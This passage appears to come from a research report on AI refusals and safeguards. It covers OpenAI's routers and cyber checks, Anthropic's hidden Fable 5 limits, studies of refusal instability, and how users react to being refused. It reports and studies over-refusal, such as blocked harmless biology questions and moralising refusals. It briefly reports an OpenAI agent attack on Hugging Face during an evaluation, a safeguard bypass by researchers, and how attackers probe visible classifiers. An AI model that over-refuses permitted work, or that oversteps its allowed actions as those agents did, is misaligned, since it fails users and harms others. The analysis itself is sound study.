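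### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that changed the model in ChatGPT when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional subjects. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the router might switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, which OpenAI had designed to handle such moments with extra care (quoted in Willison, 2025). The router worked message by message, and each switch was temporary.

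Suppose someone is planning a holiday with GPT-4o, an older model that many users liked for its manner, and mentions that he has hardly slept since his father's funeral. A different model may write the next reply, and GPT-4o may return when he asks about luggage. To him, it seems that the same friendly chatbot became cautious for one message and then went back to normal. ChatGPT would tell him which model was active if he asked, but he would be unlikely to ask unless he suspected a change.

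Many paying users were angry because they wanted to keep the model they had chosen. They couldn't turn the router off, and it wasn't clear to them when it had acted. Nield describes numerous Reddit threads in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* and quotes one user who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". These threads show what people objected to, but not how many ChatGPT users noticed a switch or minded it.

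Turley replied that the router served sensitive and emotional topics, acted only temporarily and worked much like the existing routing of questions that need longer thought. Turley didn't offer a way to opt out in that statement. One reason not to offer one is that a person in distress might be among the first to turn the safeguard off. That reason is a weaker defence of the missing notice, because labelling the reply wouldn't change how the router works. OpenAI might have worried that a label would make an upset user feel watched, but Turley didn't make that argument in the statement.

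OpenAI changed the router the next month. It had been using reasoning models, which take longer to reply, for parts of conversations that showed acute distress. OpenAI said that if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model, these parts would now go to GPT-5 Instant so that help arrived faster.

The October 2025 description names models from before GPT-6, so it may not describe how ChatGPT handles such conversations in late 2026. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes a safeguard called "safety context", which combines safety signals from several conversations. OpenAI tested it on difficult exchanges about self-harm and violence, where a single message usually doesn't reveal what the user intends. If ChatGPT uses it the same way with the public, something a user wrote on Tuesday could affect the reply to an ambiguous message on Friday.

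### OpenAI's cybersecurity checks

The cybersecurity checks began separately, in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having high cyber capability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was acting as a precaution and had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of judging intent with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing a product or from someone preparing to break into it.

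OpenAI's classifiers initially switched high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the checks at first applied to whole accounts, and affected users could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a programme for verified users. The company planned to judge individual requests instead in most cases. It also acknowledged that the classifiers might occasionally flag work unrelated to cybersecurity.

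When OpenAI wrote its explanation, only a test version of the Codex command-line program told users that their requests had been rerouted. The company promised to add this notice to other versions within days. Until then, a developer using one of those versions could get a worse answer from GPT-5.2 and reasonably blame GPT-5.3-Codex.

By June 2026, with GPT-5.6, OpenAI had introduced a pause for additional safety checks. Codex told the user that the request needed these checks and might take longer. The answer continued if it passed; otherwise the user saw "This content can't be shown". OpenAI sometimes let the user choose to retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, and said that Codex would not silently switch models through this control.

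If an account had recently sent many requests that looked risky, the checks could extend to everything it sent to the stronger GPT-5.6 models. A developer who had spent the morning testing a login page for weaknesses might then have to wait for a safety check on a request to rename some variables. OpenAI planned to share the account's status between Codex and ChatGPT, so the morning's work could also delay the answer to a question about a recipe. The status was temporary, but more risky-looking activity could prolong it.

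OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a later and shorter article, describes the same basic process for ChatGPT, Codex and the API. A check may delay the answer, which then either continues or doesn't appear. The article omits account-wide checks and the retry on a faster model, so these details may have changed. However, OpenAI still reroutes some requests. Its troubleshooting guide from late 2026 says that users approved for security work may still see a message that their request went to a fallback model.

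For operators who use the API, OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs a check, and if the answer fails, no text appears, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. The wait is longer, but this avoids the half-finished paragraph that a classifier can leave in Claude. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an exception. If an organisation has arranged for OpenAI not to retain its data, its requests to models with high or critical cyber capability can end in an error after part of the answer has arrived.

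After repeated signs of suspicious activity, OpenAI may go beyond stopping a single answer and temporarily withdraw an operator's access to the model. Suppose a tutoring company has 5,000 students on its chatbot and one of them keeps asking how to break into the school's network. If the company gives OpenAI no way to tell its students apart, all 5,000 could lose access. The other 4,999 would be refused for reasons unrelated to their own conversations.

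### When the account or the agent's actions set off the refusal

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with a second, stricter refusal boundary that the company can turn on for accounts it considers higher risk. According to the system card, Astra then refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity work it normally allows.

This makes it harder to tell which part of the system caused a refusal. The user sees an ordinary reply in Astra's own words, with no notice or error message, but the refusal may result from an assessment of the account made outside the conversation. A colleague with another account could send the same prompt and get help, and an operator who compared the two transcripts would find nothing in them to explain the difference.

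Astra also has a monitor that looks for unauthorised behaviour by the model itself. Its classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions while it uses tools, and they can stop an agent that seems to be going beyond what the user allowed. The agent's next step can therefore cause an interruption even when the user's request was ordinary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that this and the other safeguards may occasionally stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks that don't appear related to cybersecurity. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops.

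OpenAI added the monitor after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. An agent with Astra's cyber skills could do serious damage before a person noticed, which is a good reason for stopping it before investigating.

### Limits that users could not see

Most of these interventions leave some trace, even if the user has to ask for it. But when Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, it had limits that left no trace. They weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Goldman reports that Anthropic disclosed the limits in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which described the safeguard as "not visible to the user".

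Two engineers might each ask for help with code for training a large model. One sees a notice that Opus has taken over. She may be annoyed, but she knows that Fable 5 didn't write the answer and can take the work elsewhere. The other gets slow code attributed to Fable 5. He might spend the afternoon rewording his request or looking for a fault in his own files. If he is testing models for his company, he may conclude that Fable 5 is bad at this kind of programming.

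Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It could damage trust more widely, because a user who knows about a hidden limit has reason to suspect it behind any poor answer in the same field. Earlier in the year, developers had complained that Anthropic quietly made changes that worsened the performance of Claude Code, its coding tool.

The company defended the restriction by saying that it avoided helping those most willing to break its terms. Secrecy also helps a developer in that position because determined rule-breakers who can see a block know when to rephrase. But it keeps the same information from everyone else, including people whose requests the safeguard caught by mistake, who can't report a false positive they don't know about.

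Critics objected within hours, for different reasons. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected to losing access in an "under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

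By the next day, Anthropic had told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and apologised. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. According to Anthropic, by autumn it was openly switching flagged requests on topics such as distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design to an Opus model. The change addressed Lambert's objection to the secrecy but not Howard's objection, since the restriction stayed in place and Anthropic later applied a similar one to Opus 5.5.

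## Estimating the chance of a refusal in advance

Someone planning a product would like to know beforehand how often the work will stop and on what kind of request, and even a visible block comes too late for that. The evidence suggests that operators, even from outside the AI company, can often predict which kinds of work will run into refusals and roughly how often, but can rarely predict which message will cause one.

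Suppose a company runs a homework assistant for secondary schools. A pupil asks for the lyrics of a pop song to analyse in an English lesson, and the model supplies them on Monday but declines on Tuesday because it picks its words partly at random. Another pupil uploads a scanned chapter on infectious diseases, and a safety classifier flags a page that nobody at the company has read. Over the summer the developer retrains the classifier, so the company's tests from June no longer show how the product behaves in September. There may also be no clear rule about how much of a song a chatbot should quote to a pupil writing an essay about it.

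These obstacles need different responses. The company can measure random variation by repeating its tests. With better records, it could find the scanned chapter, but not the developer's opinion of its account. It has to test again after the model is retrained. For the song, a test shows how the model responds now, but the developer may not have decided how it should respond.

### The same prompt, twenty times

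In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured the random part by sending 876 harmful prompts from two public collections to four open models, 20 times each per model. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards.

The runs differed in temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero the model always picks its highest-scoring token, and at higher temperatures it picks lower-scoring tokens more often. Larsen used four temperatures from 0 to 1, with five random seeds (starting numbers for the random choices) at each. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or full help. Larsen counted a prompt as a decision flip if its replies did not all get the same label.

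| Model | Flips over all 20 runs | Flips over 5 runs at temperature 0 | Flips over 5 runs at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

On average, 24.9% of prompts flipped across the 20 runs, but this includes prompts that moved only between partial and full help. The average is 17.8% if a flip means a refusal in one run and at least partial help in another. Either way, one differing reply out of twenty is enough to count as a flip. Larsen's stricter measure counts a prompt as unstable only if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agree, and between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts met it.

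The flips at temperature zero are surprising because a model that always takes the top-scoring token should write the same reply every time. Larsen suggests rounding as the likely cause. Graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so the rounded results can differ slightly, which can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores the model picks. The rest of the reply may then differ too. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B wrote five identical replies to 73.4% of the prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

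Some of these flips were labelling errors by the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labelled the replies to nine of those prompts inconsistently. These errors account for at least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero. Larsen had a second judge label the replies of two models, and it agreed with the first 89.1% of the time. Keeping only the replies on which the judges agreed cut the flip rate for those two models from 26.8% to 17.5%, though this probably removed some real variation along with the errors.

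Operators who can set the temperature can lower it to make the model's decisions more consistent. This won't necessarily reduce refusals, because the model may consistently refuse a given prompt.

### Which prompts are unstable

Larsen sorted the prompts into topics by keyword and found that requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. Of 112 such requests, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the model is uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. These replies may also have been hard for the judge to label, since it is unclear whether a model that quotes two lines of a song and summarises the rest has complied.

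Larsen also tried to predict instability from surface features of a prompt, such as its word count, average word length and number of alarming words. Prompts with words like "bomb" or "kill" were more stable, probably because the model readily refused them. Prompts of several sentences were less stable.

The resulting classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.73. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen unstable prompt a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stable one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. If an operator has 1,000 prompts, 100 of them unstable, a classifier of this quality could catch about 67 of the unstable prompts, but it would also flag around 300 stable ones. This is good enough for choosing which prompts to test first, but far too weak for warning a customer that the next answer may be a refusal. Knowing that a prompt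 asks for song lyrics would probably help more than knowing its word count.

These figures may not apply to commercial chatbots, because Larsen tested no large or closed models, and every prompt was a single harmful message with no conversation before it. Jordan's evidence is somewhat closer to ordinary use. Six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to thousands of prompts from public test sets. Jordan then sent each refused prompt, except the plainly harmful ones, to the same model four more times. In at least 399 of about 4,500 such cases (9%), the model gave a mixture of refusals and other replies. The number of mixed cases ranged from 9 to 144 per model. This doesn't mean that large models are more consistent than small ones, since Jordan repeated prompts fewer times than Larsen and counted differently. Most of the refusals recurred every time or almost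 every time, which makes them easier to predict.

### From one turn to a whole conversation

A small chance of refusal on each turn adds up over a conversation. If each turn independently has a chance p of refusal, the chance of getting through n turns without one is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and 40 turns, this is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%.

| Chance of refusal per turn | Over 10 turns | Over 40 turns | Over 100 turns |
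|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% |

The same arithmetic shows how easily a test can miss a refusal. If the model refuses a request 10% of the time, a developer who tries it ten times has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of seeing no refusals. The developer would need 29 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Larsen recommends sampling each prompt at least three times. For Llama 3.1 8B, three samples gave the same majority label as all twenty samples about 95% of the time. Three samples are enough to find out what a model usually does, but an operator worried about occasional refusals needs more, because a request that the model refuses 10% of the time will get through three trials without a refusal 73% of the time.

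Even a long record without refusals leaves some risk of one. If an operator runs 300 independent trials without a refusal, the true refusal rate could still be about 1%, since a model with that rate would produce such a record about 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the same approximate upper limit for other refusal-free records.

### Why refusals come in clusters

In real conversations, refusals on different turns are not independent. A flagged document stays in the context and can trigger the classifier again. An earlier refusal can make the next one more or less likely, depending on the model. A restriction on an account affects everything its owner sends. Above all, people ask about the same subject many times, and some subjects draw far more refusals than others.

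The unsigned *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an informal test apparently made around the model's launch, shows how uneven this can be. It sent Fable 5 120 multiple-choice questions from an academic test, and the safeguards blocked 43 of them, or 36%. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The 36% depends entirely on the mix of subjects. A homework service that taught only mathematics might have seen no blocks at all, while its biology lessons would have been close to useless. (By the rule above, no blocks in 45 questions still leaves a rate of 6% or so possible.)

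The same average refusal rate can affect many conversations or only a few, depending on how the refusals cluster. Suppose the homework company has 1,000 conversations of 40 turns each, and 1% of the turns end in a refusal, which makes 400 refusals. If they occurred independently, they would affect about 330 conversations, usually once each. If they all occurred in 20 conversations about viruses, 98% of the pupils would never see a refusal, and the other 20 would get one on half their turns. Only the second case would lead a biology teacher to cancel her subscription, although the average is the same in both.

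The risk can also vary within one conversation. The formula still works if each turn has its own probability, based on what has happened up to that point. If 39 turns each have a 0.1% chance of refusal and one has a 50% chance, the chance of at least one refusal is about 52%, nearly all of it from the difficult turn. An operator who finds that turn in testing can do something about it, but an average over all 40 turns would hide it.

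Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test. If the company tries 30 questions ten times each, it has 300 trials but only 30 different questions. If the chatbot nearly always treats a given question the same way, a test with no refusals rules out a refusal rate above about 10%, not 1%. Jordan found that most of the variation in the effects in the main experiment was between prompts, so extra prompts added more precision than extra repeats. A company with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on varied questions from real users, and save many repeats for the few questions with mixed results.

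### Anthropic's figures for Fable 5

Developers sometimes publish an average rate, but a rate per session can differ greatly from a rate per query. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards would trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions, and that more than 95% of sessions in its early data had no fallback. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, which summarises a Fast Company article, gives the company's figure as about 0.05% of queries. That number does not appear in Anthropic's launch announcement, so it rests on the press reports. Anthropic also gave a separate figure, 0.03% of traffic, for the hidden limits on AI research.

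The two figures, 0.05% of queries and less than 5% of sessions, can both be true because a session can contain many queries. If 0.05% of queries trigger a fallback, a session of 100 independent queries has a 4.9% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9995^100). A hundred queries is a lot for a casual chat, but less unusual for a coding agent if each of its steps counts as a query. If the typical session has 20 queries, the chance is about 1%, which also fits "less than 5%".

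Clustering weakens the connection further. If each affected session had three fallbacks instead of one, a session would need about 300 queries for the figures to match. Fallbacks may cluster less than refusals, because in Anthropic's app the substitute model keeps answering after the first fallback. An operator can't settle this without knowing how the company counted queries and sessions.

Neither figure predicts much for a particular product. An average over all of Fable 5's sessions includes many people who never mention biology or security. To plan, an operator would need the rate for work like its own, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't break the figure down by subject.

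### Tests that miss something or go out of date

A test can only cover the inputs the operator thinks to include. If the homework company replays a pupil's typed question without the scanned chapter, the question will pass and the original block will look random. An operator can save most of what Anthropic's classifiers read and replay the whole context, but it can't replay Anthropic's view of the operator's account or learn how close a harmless message came to the threshold.

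A good test result can also go out of date when the safeguards change, as they did during Fable 5's first summer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls to the model three days after its launch on 9 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It gave no figure for the increase. The August retraining cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

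An operator who carefully measured Fable 5's refusal rates in its first three days would have had a rate for coding that was too low by July and a rate for biology that was far too high by mid-August. Anthropic announced both changes, so an operator who followed the news would have known to test again and roughly what to expect, but not how much the rates had changed.

Some providers let operators stay on a fixed version of a model, which helps guard against changes in the model's own behaviour. Only one of the nine model names Jordan used referred to a fixed version, so repeating the study with the other eight would test whatever the companies were serving by then. Even when the model is fixed, a company can change the product by retraining a separate classifier.

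Operators also need to test again when they upgrade to a new model. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Operators can at least use published rules to predict whether a change of model will make refusals more or less likely. Anthropic describes a search for security vulnerabilities as an ambiguous request that Fable 5's classifiers block, but its guide for Opus 5 lists scanning source code for vulnerabilities as permitted, so a programmer who learned the rule on one model would predict the wrong result on the other.

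### Asking the model

A simple way to estimate the chance of a refusal is to ask the model whether it would refuse. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model read a request, predicted whether it would refuse, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh conversation, and an automated classifier judged its response. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from safe to clearly harmful, each in three wordings.

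Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted whether it would refuse 95.7% of the time, Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 80.0%. Many of these cases were easy, because the models nearly always answered the safe questions and refused the worst ones. On requests that a model refused only some of the time, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%, depending on the model and on whether it usually answered or refused them.

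The test's design accounts for part of that fall. If a model refuses one wording out of three and makes the same prediction for all of them, it can't be right more than two times in three. Gondil also attributes the low scores more to variable behaviour than to poor self-knowledge. Gondil's conclusion that models are rarely torn between answering and refusing is weaker. It is based on the finding that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But with three replies to a request, the rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the design could hardly produce a result in that range.

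The confidence scores are useful for some models. Sonnet 4.5 gave its top score to 85% of its predictions and was right on 98.3% of those, so an operator could accept these and send the rest to a person. This would work badly with GPT-5.2, because 80% of its errors came with the top score. Llama was right on only 76.3% of its most confident predictions. The results also depend on how refusal is defined. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's overall accuracy dropped to 56.8%. All four models are now old, and an operator would have to repeat the test on its own model.

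Gondil's predictions also used no conversation history, which is a serious gap for late refusals. A model might correctly predict that it will answer a question about sherry, then refuse the same question after twenty turns about arsenic. An operator could give the model the whole conversation and ask again before each answer, which would take more time and money, but the study didn't test this. The prediction also wouldn't cover a separate classifier, because the model can't look up the classifier's threshold.

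Training a model to predict its own refusals can fail because the training data contains too few examples of them. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to explain when different instructions would change its answer. One instruction said that the user was an assistant for a children's homework programme, which should make refusal more likely, and another said that the user was a sex-education teacher working with adults. The instructions so rarely turned an answer into a refusal that the model never learned to predict that outcome. This is mildly good news for operators, since it suggests that such descriptions had little effect on that model's refusals. It also means that there is the least training data for the cases operators most want to predict.

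Explanations after a refusal are not much better as a guide. Only 6% of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected cited a policy, and 1% cited an inability to do the task. Even if a model is right to call a request harmful, the operator still doesn't know which rule applied or whether a small change would have avoided the refusal. An explanation is more useful as a guess, which the operator can test by changing the part of the request it identifies as the problem and sending the new version several times.

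### Whether developers should publish the triggers

Refusals are hard to predict from outside, but the developer could disclose what triggers them. Anthropic gave an argument against revealing too much when it apologised for Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research, writing that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). To stop attackers who rephrase after each block, a visible safeguard has to block a wider range of requests around the dangerous material, including more harmless ones. A hidden safeguard can be narrower because attackers get no feedback.

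Anthropic still made the limits visible, saying that users should know which safeguards are in place and why. The argument against visibility applies more to publishing exact thresholds than to showing that a block has occurred, since an attacker who knew the thresholds wouldn't need to probe. Repeated attempts do help attackers. Among the prompts in Larsen's study that ever got full compliance, the median number of tries needed was two, although those were small models with no separate classifier. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, even when the model has written nothing, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

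Developers may also be unable to publish a complete list of triggers, because they can describe the rules behind a classifier's training but can't list every sentence that will score above the threshold.

Operators often ask for much less than an advance estimate. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes having Codex write an export tool for his company's own customer accounts. The tool worked, but about a day later he received an automated warning for cyber abuse. He appealed, and OpenAI upheld the warning without telling him which prompt had caused it or which part of the policy applied. This is his account, and OpenAI may have seen something he left out. He asked OpenAI to identify the conversation and the policy section, and to briefly describe the behaviour that caused the warning. Someone apparently from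 OpenAI replied that this was useful feedback and promised to pass it on, but gave no timeline.

His request seems reasonable. He can't guess which part to avoid, because exporting account records is routine work for a programmer and also something a thief might want to do. If OpenAI named the conversation a day later, an attacker would learn something, especially with hundreds of accounts to experiment with, but far less than from a published threshold. OpenAI could also give the details only to customers whose identity it has checked.

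Anthropic promised that flagged AI-research requests would return a reason through the API, and its support pages list examples for each type of block, such as penetration testing or toxicology. But operators still lack a false-positive rate for each subject. Publishing these rates would help the homework company decide whether to offer biology lessons, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use them to get past the classifier.

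## What experiments and interviews show about people who are refused

The harm a refusal does depends on how people react to it, which refusal rates don't measure. Researchers have studied these reactions through rating experiments, votes and interviews. They found that people dislike being refused and that the wording of the refusal makes a large difference. Very little of this research covers refusals that follow a long stretch of help.

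### Refusals among ordinary answers

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed each of 599 adults in the United States 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Participants clicked a button to see each answer appear as if a chatbot were typing it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the answers in advance, so everyone saw the same text. Half of the answers were true, and the rest were plausible but false.

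The participants were in five groups. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals each, and two groups saw four. In each pair, one group got only "I'm unable to answer that question", and the other also got a reason, which was either that the system hadn't found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5.

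Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2, close to the lowest possible rating. Answers scored nearly two points higher on average, and people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. Adding a reason raised the score for refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 in the groups that saw two refusals. In the groups that saw four, the score rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

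Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for frequent ones. But the study used only two stock reasons, so people who saw four refusals read each reason twice and may have been as tired of the wording as of the refusals.

The refusals had little effect on how participants rated the other responses. The average score for all 18 responses was 3.38 with no refusals and 3.21 with two explained refusals. Replacing two answers rated 3.38 with two refusals rated 1.91 would lower the average to 3.22, so the refusals themselves account for almost all of the drop. The five groups also gave similar ratings at the end, when they rated the system as a whole on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. The exception was people with a strong preference for definite answers, who rated the system that never refused 0.41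 points higher than the ones that did.

Most participants had received some answers before their first refusal. The researchers put the questions in random order, so people who saw two refusals got an average of about five answers before the first one, and people who saw four got about three. But many of the earlier answers were false, and the questions were unrelated (company law and then vitamins, for example), so a refusal did not interrupt any work in progress.

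The study therefore doesn't test an abrupt refusal. Nahar and colleagues say the random order kept them from examining how a refusal affected the ratings of later answers, and suggest that future studies control when refusals occur. Their data are public, so if the survey software recorded the order each person saw, someone could check whether late refusals scored lower than early ones, although a score of 1.2 could not go much lower.

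### Refusing with part of an answer

The refusals in that experiment concerned missing knowledge. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, had already studied how people respond when a model declines because of a technical limit or a policy. According to Nahar and colleagues' summary, people found brief denials without further information more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than more informative ones. They also responded better to denials that redirected them to something else.

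In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted three of these styles: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, and a refusal that offers a related, safer topic. They added full compliance and what they call partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out anything the user could act on, without telling the user about the omission.

The study's 480 participants each put two prepared questions to each of four chatbots and rated all eight exchanges, giving 3,840 ratings. For each chatbot, the researchers assigned the participant a harmless motive for one question and a malicious motive for the other. A participant asking how to make fire without matches, for example, might play a camper who wanted to learn survival skills or a criminal who might need to destroy evidence. One of the two questions received a full answer, and the other received one of the four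 kinds of refusal. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance.

After each exchange, participants used seven-point scales to rate things like helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again. They liked full answers best, whatever their motive. They rated flat refusals lowest, especially on helpfulness, satisfaction and future use. Partial compliance lowered the positive ratings by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals with a reason and redirections fell between partial compliance and flat refusals. Refusals with a reason did slightly better than redirections because people found them more transparent.

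The assigned motive had almost no effect on the ratings overall. How well a reply matched the participant's expectations explained much more of the variation, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The same people judged the match and gave the other ratings, all within a minute or so, and someone annoyed by a reply would probably mark it down on everything.

Motive did matter in one comparison, where people playing a malicious role reacted more negatively to a refusal than people playing a harmless role who had been refused by mistake. This seems odd, but participants may have been imagining how frustrated a criminal would feel. Zheng and colleagues also couldn't confirm that people stayed in their roles.

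The result for partial compliance has a more serious weakness, which is that participants rated each reply immediately, before anyone could have tried to use it. A camper who reads that people have long made fire with friction and sunlight may be satisfied at first, but much less so when trying to light one. The vague reply also hides the fact that it is a refusal, and such concealment was the main objection to Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research. A reply with the same general information and a clear statement of what was left out might do nearly as well, but this experiment didn't include one.

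Zheng and colleagues found that nine models from 2024 and 2025 used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. Training may partly explain this, because the automated judges that developers use to score replies often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, even though people liked it best.

### Refusals in head-to-head votes

Participants in these experiments judged replies to questions someone else had written, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, type their own. Two models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand, trained a classifier on them and used it to sort the rest. The classifier matched the hand labels 88% of the time on replies not used to train it.

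Pasch classed a refusal as ethical if the model declined on grounds such as safety, law or propriety, and as technical if it lacked the information or ability. Replies that gave a caveat and then attempted the task were kept separate from both.

| Reply | Share of replies | Won, all pairings | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | n/a |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 1.2% | 38% | 27% |
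| Answer with a technical caveat | 5.7% | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 4% |

Normal answers win only 36% of the time because nearly a third of their comparisons end in a tie. Ethical refusals win half as often as technical ones overall. Against a normal answer, they win less than a third as often as technical refusals do. When Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, reply length and how closely the replies matched the prompt, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by about 21.

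Pasch suggests that people take an ethical refusal as a judgement of their intentions and a technical one as an ordinary limit of the system. That may be part of the explanation, but the two kinds of refusal also respond to different kinds of request. A visitor who asks for today's gold price may suspect that the other model made up its figure, while one who asks for a rude joke can see that the other model has told one. The adjustment doesn't remove this difference.

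Visitors were somewhat more forgiving when the request was plainly bad. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time on prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged and 7% on the others. About 70% of the ethical refusals were to prompts the tool hadn't flagged, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Some of these were probably over-refusals, but the tool covers only certain kinds of harmful content, so the 70% doesn't show how many.

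An increase of one standard deviation in the length of an ethical refusal was associated with a gain of nine percentage points in its win rate, which is large given that the average is 8%. Longer refusals usually have room for a reason or an alternative, so people may have liked those rather than the length itself.

The format exaggerates how heavily users penalize a refusal in ordinary use. In the Arena, the visitor sees a refusal next to another model's attempt and can choose the attempt without giving anything up. Someone using a single chatbot has no such comparison and may not know that another model would have answered. Pasch also left out all multi-turn conversations, about 14% of the original data, to keep the votes easy to interpret. This removed every case in which a refusal could have followed earlier help.

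### What current models say when they decline

The models in these studies are old by late 2026, and the wording of refusals has changed since. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the companies' models apologised in 4% or fewer.

About 90% of refusals across the 16 models stated directly that the model would not do what the user asked. None were softened with hedging, and only 3% gave an explanation first. However, 55% offered help with something else, and 39% provided a safer alternative in the same reply. The people in Wester and colleagues' study would probably have preferred these replies to a bare denial.

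The reasons chatbots give for refusing can sound like a reprimand. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o, a much older model, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Zappavigna (2025), in *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that*, found a similar moral tone in refusals where the chatbot apologized and then told users what was "important" and "not appropriate".

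Together, these figures and Pasch's don't show that a model should stop giving ethical reasons, because Pasch counted a refusal as ethical based on the concern behind it, even if it gave no reason. His worst-performing group therefore includes a bare "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" in reply to a question about hacking. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a refusal with a reason did better than one without. The evidence supports giving a reason, but doesn't show whether the reason should be about the user's request or the company's rules. None of these experiments isolates the effect of an apology either.

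Tone is easier to criticise when the user may be vulnerable. In about 40% of refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm, models described the request as wrong. Li and colleagues note that clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude towards people who may already feel ashamed. Sympathetic refusals can also offend. Some models answered violent requests by suggesting that the user see a mental health professional, which someone writing a thriller might find more insulting than a plain refusal.

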